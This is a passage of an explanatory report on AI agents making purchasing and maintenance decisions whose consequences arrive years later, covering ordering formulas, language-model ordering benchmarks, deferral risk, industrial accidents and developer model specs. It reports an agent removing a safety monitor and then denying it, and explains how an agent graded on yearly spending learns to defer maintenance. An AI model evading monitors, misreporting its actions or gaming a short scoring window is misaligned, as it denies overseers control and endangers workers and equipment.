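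3. **Split the order if news will arrive between the parts.** A manufacturer that is ending production may accept orders for several more months. The agent could order 100 units now and decide on the rest after the company has settled whether to close a plant. The first order should contain only what the company would want in nearly every scenario, because a second order can add units but cannot remove them. Splitting may also cost the company a volume discount, and a cancellable order does the same job where the supplier will sell one.
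4. **Hold common parts.** Four plants with separate stocks, each with the demand described above, need safety margins of 31 units each, or 123 in total. If they all use the same part and share one stock, they need only about 61, because a busy month at one plant can offset a quiet month at another. The saving nearly disappears if the agent has made the same mistake about all four. With a shared 20% doubt about the mean, separate stocks need a total margin of about 389 and a common stock about 374.
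5. **Test the order against a wrong mean.** The agent should work out what its chosen order would cost if average demand were well above or below the forecast.

For the final purchase, the last step gives these expected costs:

| Units ordered | True mean 70 | True mean 100 | True mean 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $166,000 | $373,000 | $631,000 |
| 100 | $55,000 | $120,000 | $295,000 |
| 138 | $69,000 | $53,000 | $92,000 |
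| 150 | $80,000 | $56,000 | $65,000 |

If the three means are equally likely, ordering 150 is better than ordering 138, with an average cost of $67,000 instead of $71,000. If the original forecast was right, ordering 150 costs only $3,000 more. Ordering 60 is bad in every column, so the agent can reject it without knowing which forecast is right.

### What happened at Microchip

Long lead times can also cause buyers and sellers across a whole market to misjudge what is needed. During the chip shortage that began in the pandemic, the American chipmaker Microchip Technology ran a preferred supply program under which customers could not cancel or reschedule their orders. The company admits in *Microchip at TD Cowen Conference* that the program pushed stock on customers who no longer needed it and damaged its relationships with some of them.

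The slump that followed lasted years. *Microchip at JPMorgan Conference* reports that Microchip itself held 251 days' worth of stock in March 2025, down from 266 in December. In May 2026, its chief executive, Steve Sanghi, was still telling investors that the correction was nearly over. MarketBeat's *Microchip Technology Says Inventory Slump Is Nearing End* gives his explanation, which is the company's own account but not a flattering one. He said that artificial demand had opened a large gap between what customers ordered and what they used, and that the limits on cancelling had prolonged the downturn.

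The order-up-to formula can produce artificial demand without any panic, though some of the customers may have panicked too. If the lead time for the part with a demand of 10 a month rises from 12 months to 36, S rises from about 138 to 391, and every buyer who follows the formula places a single extra order for about 253 units. That is about two years' demand, although nobody is using any more parts than before. The supplier sees a boom and its queue gets longer, which raises S again. When lead times fall back, the same buyers may order nothing for two years.

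An agent buying in such a market should base its forecast on what the plants use, and should ask whether a longer lead time is likely to last before raising S by the full amount. It should not add a further margin because other firms are rushing to order, since S already allows for the queue and the extra margin would count the delay twice.

### How language models order

Between August 2025 and May 2026, four studies tested how language models place orders. Developers have since replaced all the tested models with newer ones, so the scores are out of date. A company should still check a current agent for the kinds of mistakes the studies found.

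Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, put five models through five simulated ordering tasks. One was the newsvendor problem, played for 20 rounds. People who play it tend to order too close to average demand, and the study measured this with an anchoring factor α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

An α of 0 means the player places the best order, and an α of 1 means the player orders the average. In the version where shortages cost more than surpluses, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. GPT-4.1 scored 0.405, GPT-4o scored 1 or slightly less depending on the wording, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, which means it moved away from the average in the wrong direction.

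With the same α in the ten-year purchase, GPT-4.1 would order about 123 units at an expected cost of $61,000, only $8,000 above the minimum. GPT-4o would order about 100, at $120,000, and DeepSeek-V3 about 86, at $191,000. The expected cost therefore rises slowly at first as anchoring increases, then quickly. Prompting the fifth model, Qwen-2.5-72B, to reflect more carefully cut its α from 0.7 to 0.255.

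When lead times were uncertain, Qwen-2.5-72B and GPT-4o ordered too much. Qwen held enough stock for nearly seven periods of demand and still ran out in 26% of periods, as can happen when stock arrives at the wrong time. GPT-4.1 ran out about as often with a third of the stock and at half the cost.

*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested older models: GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. Each played 15 rounds, repeated ten times, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The product sold for 12 francs and cost either 3, which makes shortages expensive, or 9, which makes surpluses expensive. The figures for people come from an experiment published in 2000.

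| Buyer | Average order, shortages expensive (best: 225) | Average order, surpluses expensive (best: 75) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |
| People | 177 | 134 |

GPT-4 should have cut its order by 150 units when surpluses became expensive, and it cut it by 7. LLaMA-8B raised its order.

In another experiment, the models received the formula for the best order, and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. When shortages were expensive, the best order was 1,125, and GPT-4o ordered 1,126 on average. GPT-4 ordered 1,112, because it often worked out the right answer and then adjusted it, citing risk. This is a small case of the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states a correct diagnosis but doesn't act on it. LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002, less than average demand. Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases come from the models' architecture, not from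 missing knowledge. That seems too strong for GPT-4o, which got almost everything right once it had the formula.

The two studies differ on whether models chase demand, that is, move each order towards the previous round's demand. Liu and colleagues found that when demand ranged from 1 to 300, GPT-4o did so in 83% to 100% of rounds after its largest misses, while people usually left their orders unchanged. Zhao and colleagues found less chasing in models than in people. The studies measured chasing differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Chasing would be especially harmful with a three-year lead time, because one busy month is almost no help in predicting demand three years later.

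### Formulas, models and people

Baek and colleagues tested whether a language model should replace the order-up-to formula or work with it. They built 1,320 test cases, 720 with invented demand and 600 with real sales from the clothing chain H&M, each covering about a year of weekly orders. Depending on the case, deliveries were immediate, took four weeks, or took one to three weeks with a one-in-four chance of never arriving. A score of 1 represents the profit from serving every customer without ever having stock left over.

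The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's scores on the H&M sales. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) recalculated these scores in *SabreAgent*, which presents a later system given the same test. The last column covers all 1,320 cases.

| Method | Immediate delivery | Four weeks | Uncertain, some orders lost | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Model alone | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
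| Model forecasts, formula orders | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Formula suggests, model orders | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| SabreAgent | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Best possible | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

With immediate delivery, the model alone beat the formula, partly because it could use facts such as when people buy swimwear. With a four-week wait it did worse than the formula, partly because it tracked outstanding orders poorly. When orders could get lost, the model beat the formula again because it could infer that a shipment was never coming, while the formula kept counting the lost parts as stock.

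When buying parts with long lead times, it seems best to let the formula do the arithmetic and have the model watch for changes in demand and for orders that have gone wrong.

The model alone also barely responded to the critical ratio, which is the most important number to account for in a final purchase. As the ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the model should have kept much more spare stock, but the share of weeks it ended with stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%. With the formula alone, the share rose from 47% to 60%.

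SabreAgent takes the division of labour further. It uses a language model only before ordering begins, to draw up seasonal patterns and help choose an ordering rule. Its statistical core scored 0.618 without the model's contributions, which added about 0.014. It also corrects for lost sales. The standard formula counts unmet demand against stock on order, so it orders too much if customers who found the shelf empty went elsewhere. But the core is designed around the benchmark's costs, in which placing an order is free, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a real purchasing department.

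Both sets of results probably overstate how well the agents would do in practice, because the agents could see the true demand even in weeks when the shelf was empty. In a real storeroom, that information is often unavailable.

Baek and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which 69 people played three of the H&M cases. Those who chose the orders themselves after seeing the formula's suggestion, the model's suggestion and the model's reasons scored 0.534. The model alone scored 0.482 on the same cases. People who could only give the model general guidance every four weeks scored 0.464, so occasional advice did not help. The people who chose the orders themselves often improved on the model's suggestions by noticing lost shipments that it had missed.

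### Good on average, unreliable in any one run

The Beer Game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next in line. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. Small changes in sales tend to turn into large swings in the factory's orders, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues gave all four roles to language models. They ran each 25-week game 30 times with identical customer demand and compared the costs with those of more than 100 students. With GPT-5 mini, costs were on average 33% lower than the student teams' costs, and with Qwen-3 4B, a small model, they were 77% lower.

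Costs varied a lot from run to run. GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644, well above the student average of about 5,900 to 6,900, a range that depends on which model's saving is used to calculate it. Llama 4 Maverick's costs varied even more, and Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost 2,847 against an average of 1,585. Orders also varied between runs, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. This variation was greater for players further from the customer, and it grew as the weeks went by.

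This matters more for long-lead parts than for groceries. Over thousands of small orders, a company may get close to the average result, but one final purchase gives it only one result, which could be far from the average.

Asking the model the same question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, which suggests that the model lacked a stable rule and was not just making random slips. Long and colleagues lowered costs by further training Qwen-3 4B on many simulated games, reinforcing the orders that led to lower costs than comparable ones. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952 and its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. The four roles shared one model in this training. When each role had its own model, trained on that role's costs, the results were worse than with no training.

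Capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand was an easier remedy. It cut the untrained Qwen model's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst run by 45%.

All these delays are short. The longest fixed lead time in the last two studies was four weeks. SMB Bench and STOCKTAKE test delayed consequences in simulated businesses, but a three-year wait for a part is a much harder case. A company would also need to think about how to set a spending limit before using one for such parts. A limit of twice the usual yearly demand would prevent panic buying, but it would also hold a sensible agent to 20 units when the right final purchase was 138.

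## Deferring maintenance

The overhaul scheduler's early results nearly always look good, but its risk grows while it waits, because the machine keeps wearing out.

### How wear changes the risk

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that equipment still working now will fail. For some equipment, it hardly changes with age. If only lightning ever destroys a certain circuit board, a nine-year-old board is no more likely to fail this year than a new one, and replacing it early achieves nothing. But bearings, seals and valves lose material as they run, so their hazard rate rises.

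Engineers often describe failure times with a Weibull distribution, which has two parameters. The scale is the age by which about 63% of units have failed. The shape sets how the hazard rate changes: it stays constant if the shape is 1, falls with age if the shape is lower, and rises if it is higher. For a compressor with a shape of 3 and a scale of 10 years, the chance of reaching age t without a failure is

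exp(−(t/10)³),

and the hazard rate is

(3/10) × (t/10)² per year.

That gives 0.3% a year at age one, 7.5% at age five and 30% at age ten.

### Putting off one overhaul

Suppose the compressor is due for an overhaul at year 5 that would make it as good as new. If the agent defers the overhaul by a year, the chance of a failure in that year is

1 − exp(−(0.6³ − 0.5³)) = 1 − exp(−0.091) ≈ 8.7%.

The compressor's overhaul costs $100,000, and capital costs 8% a year. A failure costs $500,000, and the compressor will still need the overhaul.

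| Years deferred | Chance of failure | Interest saved | Added expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | $8,000 | $43,000 |
| 2 | 20% | $17,000 | $94,000 |
| 3 | 32% | $26,000 | $147,000 |

The last column leaves out the small risk that the compressor would have carried even after an overhaul.

Within the year, a one-year deferral costs on average about $35,000 more than it saves. But about 91 times in 100, the compressor will keep running and the company will have spent nothing, so the deferral will look free.

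An agent graded on yearly spending will learn to defer maintenance, even without a lucky run. Its graded window, the period whose results count towards its reward or score, is one year. Within that window, an overhaul costs $100,000, while deferring it costs about $52,000 on average, from an 8.7% chance of a $600,000 failure, because the overhaul itself usually falls into the next window. The agent would still find deferral cheaper if it practised on a million simulated years with every failure counted in full.

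Deferring still costs less than the overhaul in year 6 ($72,000 on average) and year 7 ($93,000), but more in year 8 ($117,000). An agent that minimized each year's spending would therefore overhaul the compressor three years late, with about a one-in-three chance that the compressor would fail before then.

One remedy is to charge the agent the added expected loss, $43,000 here, on the day it defers maintenance, whatever happens afterwards. Readings of the compressor's condition can also be used to reward the agent earlier.

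### Learning from forty compressors

A company with one compressor would see about one failure for every eleven or twelve such deferrals, or roughly one every seventy years if it deferred maintenance once every six years.

If the company defers maintenance on 40 similar compressors at once, it should expect about 3.5 failures within the year (40 × 8.7%). The chance of seeing none is below 3%. If the company had believed that the risk was only 2%, it would probably change its mind after seeing the results, since the chance of three or more failures is 69% at the true risk of 8.7% and only 5% at 2%.

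This evidence comes quickly, but it is expensive. Deferring all 40 overhauls adds about $1.7m of expected loss and saves $320,000 in interest. It is much cheaper to learn from past deferrals. A manufacturer, or a group of companies that share records, may know how dozens of similar machines fared in their sixth and seventh years, and the agent should ask before it repeats the experiment. It needs the ages of the machines that kept running as well as those that failed, because it can't calculate a hazard rate without knowing how many machines reached the same age safely.

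The machines must also be similar in the ways that affect failure. Forty identical pumps are not a useful pool if ten of them handle sandy water. And if all 40 compressors run on the same bad batch of oil, they will fail at about the same time, and their failures will count as little more than one observation.

### How deferrals interact

An agent that judges each deferral separately can get every one of them nearly right and still put the plant in danger.

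One reason is that workshops have limited capacity. Suppose the 40 compressors have staggered overhauls, with eight due each year, and the workshop can handle nine. If the company skips one year's overhauls to save money, it starts the next year eight behind and catches up by one a year, so the backlog lasts eight years. Over those eight years, the late overhauls lead to about three extra failures. The agent would have expected 0.7 if it had counted only the first year. Each failure also takes up workshop time, which prolongs the backlog.

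Energy Voice reports that some North Sea platforms had tens of thousands of hours of safety-critical maintenance outstanding after the pandemic. Parts shortages add to these backlogs. The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea* describes a platform where workers had not replaced pumps critical to a crane because another platform needed the pumps first. Nobody had formally deferred the work, so nobody had assessed whether the crane was safe to use in the meantime.

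Two late jobs can also contribute to the same accident. In February 2015, an explosion hit a pollution-control device at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found several causes, which CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) sets out. Two of them were equipment that had run past its maintenance or inspection date:

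- A valve was supposed to help keep hydrocarbons away from air while the unit was on standby. ExxonMobil's own estimate of its reliability assumed four to five years between overhauls, but the valve had run for six.
- A heat exchanger was due for cleaning and inspection in September 2013. Workers could not isolate it because another valve would not close, so the company left it running until the next planned shutdown, in June 2015.

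The exchanger leaked and raised the pressure on the hydrocarbon side. The worn valve could no longer seal, and when operators reduced the steam holding the hydrocarbons back, the hydrocarbons flowed through the unit to a device that produces sparks. ExxonMobil had reviewed both kinds of failure in advance and listed only a financial consequence for each.

The company knew at the time how long the valve had been in service, and on the day of the explosion managers knew it was leaking. The heat exchanger's role is easier to see in hindsight, and the CSB accepts that a typical hazard analysis could have missed it.

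Deferring an inspection also removes evidence that the next decision needs. According to Offshore Engineer's *The need for inspection*, Marathon had not removed insulation to inspect some pipework on its Brae Alpha platform since 1983, and it missed an inspection planned for 2015. Without that inspection, an agent would have no sign of corrosion and might take this as evidence that the pipework was sound. Missed inspections can also be hard to spot. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE (2025), found that some inspection backlogs on floating oil production and storage vessels were not visible within the overall maintenance backlog.

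Evidence can also disappear when someone changes jobs. In October 2021, Honeywell inspected a reboiler, a vessel that heats chemicals, at its plant in Geismar, Louisiana, and found its shell close to the minimum safe thickness. According to CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report on Toxic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents* (2025), managers approved a replacement in February 2022. CSB's *Three Catastrophic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents at Honeywell Geismar* (2025) reports that the only employee with working knowledge of the reboiler's condition left in April, and that Honeywell never reassigned the project or funded it, although it paid for others with lower priority. The reboiler exploded in January 2023 and released more than 800 pounds of toxic hydrogen fluoride. Honeywell seems to have deferred the replacement through inaction, without anyone deciding to.

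### The Fern Hollow Bridge

On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh fell about 100 feet into a park, carrying a bus and four cars with it. Several people were hurt, two of them seriously. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, blamed the city's failure to act on repeated recommendations for repairs. Its report, *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge* (2024), is detailed enough for readers to separate what people knew before the collapse from what investigators learned afterwards.

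Inspectors had reported holes in the bridge's steel legs since at least 2005. From 2007, they recommended repairing the legs in every report but one, with a priority code that allowed about two years for the work. The city never made the repairs, and by 2015 some of the holes were a foot across.

The city did act on more urgent codes. Four items received the top code over those years: two concerning weight-limit signs, one a corroded light pole and one a loosening cross-brace. The state's tracking system produced reports only on the top two codes. A state engineer told investigators that everything else would "fall off of any type of report".

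In 2009, the city installed steel cables as a stopgap until it could replace the bracing on the legs, and it postponed a rust-inhibiting coating because of the weather. Investigators found no evidence that it finished either job.

The most important facts emerged only after the collapse. The collapse began at a steel plate in the southwest leg that had lost about seven-eighths of its thickness. The bridge could not stand without that plate, but the diagram inspectors used to identify such critical parts left out the legs. The NTSB concluded that if the diagram had included them, inspectors would probably have given the holes the top code, which requires action within seven days. The inspectors also did not properly measure how much steel remained, although the NTSB doubts that better measurements would have changed the city's response.

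Even the bridge's overall rating of "poor" did not make it stand out, because about 7% of American bridges are rated that low. So the city could not have known which plate would fail, or when. But anyone could have seen at the time that a repair due within two years was still undone after fourteen.

An agent that ranks repairs by a fixed priority code could easily make the same mistake. The code on the legs stayed the same while the holes grew, and each year other work was more urgent. An agent should recalculate the risk of an overdue job at every inspection and raise the job's priority as the risk grows.

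### When deferral is right

An agent that never deferred anything would waste money, and it could hurt people too. Going back to the compressor, the average yearly cost of overhauls and failures depends on how often the company overhauls it. These figures ignore interest:

| Years between overhauls | Average cost per year |
|---|---|
| 2 | $52,000 |
| 3 | $38,000 |
| 5 | $33,000 |
| 6 | $35,000 |
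| 7 | $38,000 |
| 8 | $42,000 |

Overhauling every three years costs as much as overhauling every seven, but only the second mistake shows up as breakdowns.

The earlier comparison also somewhat understated the value of deferral because it counted only the interest saved. If every later overhaul moves back as well, the company gets most of another year's use from an overhaul it has already paid for. On the five-year schedule, that is worth about $31,000. A one-year deferral then loses about $12,000 instead of $35,000.

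A good inspection can turn that loss into a gain. Suppose a $5,000 inspection would catch four out of five failures in time to prevent them. The added expected loss from deferring would fall from $43,000 to about $9,000. Including the inspection, deferring would cost about $14,000, compared with a benefit of $31,000.

Maintenance can itself cause accidents. HSE's *Human Factors Guidance for Selecting Appropriate Maintenance Strategies* states that human error during maintenance will inevitably lead to some accidents over time. In Inspectioneering's *CSB releases safety bulletin into 2015 chemical release* (2017), the CSB's chairperson at the time says that more than a third of the incidents it investigated happened during maintenance, and that 86 people died in them. This is a good reason to avoid overhauls that a machine does not need, but it doesn't show that deferring the work would have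 saved those people, since someone would have had to do most of it eventually.

Honeywell's Geismar plant had one accident after deferring maintenance and another during maintenance. In 2007, the company identified a better type of gasket for piping that carried hydrogen fluoride, but chose to replace the old ones gradually. In 2021, one of the old gaskets failed and killed a worker. Three years later, in the same unit, a contractor was seriously injured while changing gaskets, when opening piping that still contained hydrogen fluoride.

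Equipment with a constant hazard rate gains nothing from an overhaul. If the hazard rate falls with age, as it can when faulty parts or poor assembly cause early failures, an overhaul may make a reliable machine more likely to fail. An agent should therefore check that a type of machine wears out before accepting the overhaul schedule as a safe default.

### Conditions for a defensible deferral

Regulators accept that companies sometimes defer maintenance, but they expect a reason. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Operations Engineer's *Under pressure from COVID*, British companies could run equipment past its examination date only if it was critical for essential work and still safe to use. They also had to show that they had tried to get it examined, taken competent advice on the added risk, and acted to manage that risk.

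An agent that proposes a deferral should do five things:

1. State the condition evidence. This means recent readings that could actually reveal the expected fault. ExxonMobil tested its valve at Torrance by partly closing it, which showed that the valve could move but not whether it was too worn to seal.
2. State the added risk as a number. The agent should compare the risk of deferring with the risk after an overhaul done on time, and include injuries as well as costs. After Torrance, the CSB called for a risk evaluation whenever safety-critical equipment runs past its interval, covering startup, shutdown and standby as well as normal running.
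3. Name a compensating inspection. The proposal should give its date and the result that would end the deferral early. An agent might, for example, order a vibration test in three months and bring the overhaul forward if the reading has risen by a fifth.
4. Set an expiry date. When it arrives, the company should overhaul the machine or stop it, unless someone makes a fresh case with new evidence. The agent should also check that the workshop will have room for the job by then.
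5. Limit repeat deferrals. Three one-year deferrals of the compressor carry risks of 9%, 12% and 16%, and each may seem only slightly worse than the last. The agent should measure the risk from the original due date, which gives 32%, and the limit should apply to that total.

If an agent cannot supply one of these, it should schedule the overhaul. For a machine that does wear out, the agent should treat a missing reading as a reason to inspect the machine, not as evidence that it is in good condition.

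### What reinforcement learning has achieved

Researchers were using reinforcement learning to plan maintenance for bridges, roads and pipes before companies began using language-model agents. The programs usually train on a simulated network, choosing what to inspect or repair and observing the results over many simulated years.

Early work often split maintenance decisions among several cooperating agents. *IMP-MARL* (2023) is a shared set of simulated infrastructure problems for testing such teams. *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution* (2024) applied the approach to transport infrastructure. The agents learn together but act separately, so no single program has to consider every possible combination of repairs.

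More recent work deals with larger networks and tighter budgets. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* (2025) presents a method for planning several years of maintenance for thousands of assets that deteriorate in different ways. The assets share a limited budget, so repairing one may mean deferring another. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) addresses a similar problem by dividing the decision into levels.

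Two papers from 2026 also examine how far anyone can rely on the resulting policies. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* examines what is lost when separate agents manage parts of one system. *COOL-MC* verifies and explains learned policies for maintaining a network of bridges, which would help an engineer who has to approve a plan twenty years before seeing whether it works.

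These are useful advances in planning, but a plan learned in simulation depends on the simulation's deterioration model. Researchers often fit that model to past inspections, for example by estimating how often a bridge goes from fair to poor condition within a year. They can also use published curves of how road surfaces decline with age.

Inspection ratings and the models fitted to them can mislead. The main structure of the Fern Hollow Bridge was rated "poor" from 2011 until the bridge collapsed, even as the holes in its legs grew. Federal engineers later judged that the rating should have been one or two grades lower. A model fitted to many records like that would predict that a bridge in poor condition will stay as it is. Owners also repair most assets before they fail, so inspection records contain few examples of the long neglect that an agent might cause by deferring maintenance.

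A wrong model can easily reverse the decision. If a simulator set the compressor's scale to 20 years instead of 10, a one-year deferral would carry a 1.1% chance of failure and add about $5,600 of expected loss. Since deferring saves $8,000 in interest, the agent would learn to defer, which is correct in that simulator. Testing the agent in the same simulator would not reveal the error.

Models can also omit interactions between deferrals. *Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* leaves correlated deterioration, such as neighbouring pipes corroding together, for future work. A simulator that omits this correlation will underestimate the chance that many parts awaiting repair fail at once.

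In *Multi-Stage Stochastic Optimization and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Dynamic Inspection* (2026), a program learns where to send inspectors in simulations where an inspection can prevent later failures because someone deals with the damage it finds. This assumption is sensible for a well-run network, but it would have been wrong for the legs of the Fern Hollow Bridge. A company should check how often its own inspections lead to repairs before it trains an agent on the same assumption.

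## Asking for approval and leaving a record for later

An agent that will not see its results for years can still ask someone for approval before it acts. It can also leave a written record, so that a person or a later model can correct the decision when the evidence is available. Both take people's time, so an agent should not ask for approval for every minor purchase.

### The Heaven or Hell problem

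Learning theory offers a short argument that an agent sometimes has to ask for help. Suppose it must choose between two actions it cannot tell apart, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

Suppose Heaven earns one point a day and Hell earns none. If the agent picks the first action with probability q, it can expect q points a day if that action leads to Heaven, and 1 − q if the other one does. At least one of those figures is no higher than one-half, whatever q is, so the agent cannot guarantee more than half the available points. Learning quickly does not help, because the agent finds out which action was right only when it can no longer switch.

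A company faces a small version of this when it has one old compressor, two possible lubricants, and seals that nobody makes any more. If one of the lubricants dissolves the seals, the company can't find out which by trying them without risking seals it can't replace. But it can ask a technician who has worked on the same model and may know.

Most earlier guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can make up for any error later. Others score the agent only on how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell is a success by that standard, because every action there earns the same reward. A company would make the same mistake if it graded a parts buyer each year on how well the buyer managed with the stock on hand, because it would overlook the final purchase that left the stock too low.

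### Learning from a mentor

Plaut and colleagues give the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent observes its situation and decides whether to ask for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the agent then acts. The agent starts with no knowledge, nobody resets it after a mistake, and it may never meet exactly the same situation twice.

The agent's regret is the total reward the mentor could expect from the same starting point, minus the total the agent can expect. Plaut and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, an agent can come to perform about as well as the mentor, with its average regret per decision shrinking towards zero as the decisions add up, while the share of decisions on which it asks the mentor also shrinks towards zero.

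The proof assumes local generalization, which means that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the more the situations differ. The agent mostly acts alone in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. If an engineer has approved a three-month deferral for a four-year-old compressor with clean oil, the agent can reasonably treat a similar machine the same way. It should ask again about one that has been pumping wet gas.

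The proof has three steps. The first adapts ordinary learning algorithms, which work when no single error is ruinous, to learn only from the answers to their questions. The second has the agent also ask questions in unfamiliar situations, which makes it avoid catastrophe. The third shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every environment of this kind will also earn nearly as much as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this would be false of a single environment, such as one plant, where an agent might stay out of trouble by doing nothing useful. It holds because the guarantee has to cover all environments, including those where doing nothing causes a catastrophe.

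Learning from what the mentor would do is useful for decisions with slow results mainly because it is fast. The agent can see the mentor's choice the same day, instead of waiting three years for a part to arrive.

### Where the mentor result runs out

The guarantee is weak when situations are complicated. The bound on total regret grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, such as a machine's age, load and vibration. Suppose each decision can cost the agent at most one point. Leaving out constant factors, the bound then works out as follows:

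| Dimensions (n) | Bound on total regret after a million decisions | Decisions before the average falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 178,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 10⁴⁴ |

With ten dimensions, the guarantee allows the agent to incur more than half of the maximum possible loss over a million decisions. The parts buyer, which places 2,400 orders a year, would take over 400 years to make that many decisions. This is a worst case, and a real agent would probably do far better. But the theorem shows only that learning from a mentor is possible in principle, and a company can't use it to work out how many questions its own agent will need.

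The theorem also compares the agent with its mentor, who may be wrong. A maintenance manager who changes jobs every three years has approved many deferrals and seen few of the results. An agent that learned from this manager would copy the manager's habits, good and bad, and still have no regret by the theorem's measure. Plaut and colleagues describe an earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can outdo a flawed mentor, but only if the mentor sometimes takes the best action and never takes an unsafe one. A manager who has never seen a late failure can't promise to avoid unsafe actions.

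A company should therefore choose mentors who have seen how such decisions turn out. For compressors, these might be the technicians who strip down worn machines, or the manufacturer's service engineers. The agent should also ask what an answer is based on, because "we've always done it that way" may mean nobody has ever checked.

Many errors that surface late happen in situations that look familiar. At the Fern Hollow Bridge, an agent that judged similarity by the bridge's rating would have found nothing new to ask about, even as the holes grew. So an agent should ask for approval in unfamiliar situations and also when a decision will be hard to reverse by the time evidence of an error arrives, even if it has made many similar decisions.

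Finally, the length of the period matters. Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" informally for an error that ruins everything at once, but their measure of regret also counts slow losses that arrive before the period ends. An agent measured over a single year could match its mentor almost perfectly and still leave several compressors worn out.

### What developers tell their models

AI developers publish rules on some of this. Anthropic publishes a long document that it trains its Claude models on, and OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the revision partly by models' need for good judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. Slow harm is often such a situation.

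In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith say they do not want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if someone asks it to. They also list eight factors that affect how much weight a possible harm deserves. The list includes reversibility as part of severity, but not how long the harm takes to show.

OpenAI's wording is broader. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. A breakdown in year seven is foreseeable, so this covers slow harm, but only if the model considers consequences that far ahead.

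The Spec also includes the principle "Control and communicate side effects". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved this principle from root level, which only OpenAI controls, to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. It could make some difference in a plant, where a manager in a hurry might tell the agent not to worry about the workshop's backlog. A company that wants to prevent such overrides should do so in its own instructions.

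The new Spec also requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even when the task shows signs of being a simulation or a test. This rule is useful for slow decisions because an order that produces no visible result for three years can look a lot like a simulation. Mowshowitz fairly asks why the rule mentions only side effects, since the transformer itself is a direct effect of ordering it.

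Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to comply if Anthropic asks it to stop, because this "null action" is "rarely going to be harmful". OpenAI likewise wants GPT to support correction and shutdown. Maintenance can be one of the rare exceptions. If someone pauses the overhaul scheduler for a month while a deferral is running out, a worn compressor keeps running. The agent should still stop when asked, since people need to be able to stop a faulty agent without having to persuade it. But someone must be able to find out which deadlines fall within that month. Askell and Carlsmith accept that inaction in general has drawbacks, and tell Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

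The two companies also write about long-term interests, though mostly the user's. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate interests. OpenAI wants GPT to point out consequences that a user has overlooked, without treating its guess about what the user will eventually want as a decision already made. This is good advice for the compressor case. The agent should tell the manager that saving $8,000 in interest adds $43,000 of expected loss, then leave the choice to whoever has the authority to make it.

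None of these passages has a separate rule for harm that is both slow and irreversible. Their general wording about severity and foreseeable consequences covers such harm, but the model has to identify the delay itself. They also don't specify whether a $2m transformer needs a signature, so the deploying company has to write that rule.

A published rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour it describes. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

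### When a question is worth asking

Both developers worry about agents that ask too much as well as too little. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. The previous version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) sensibly suggested that the model work out which actions depend heavily on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask about those.

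An agent can put rough numbers on this. It should ask when

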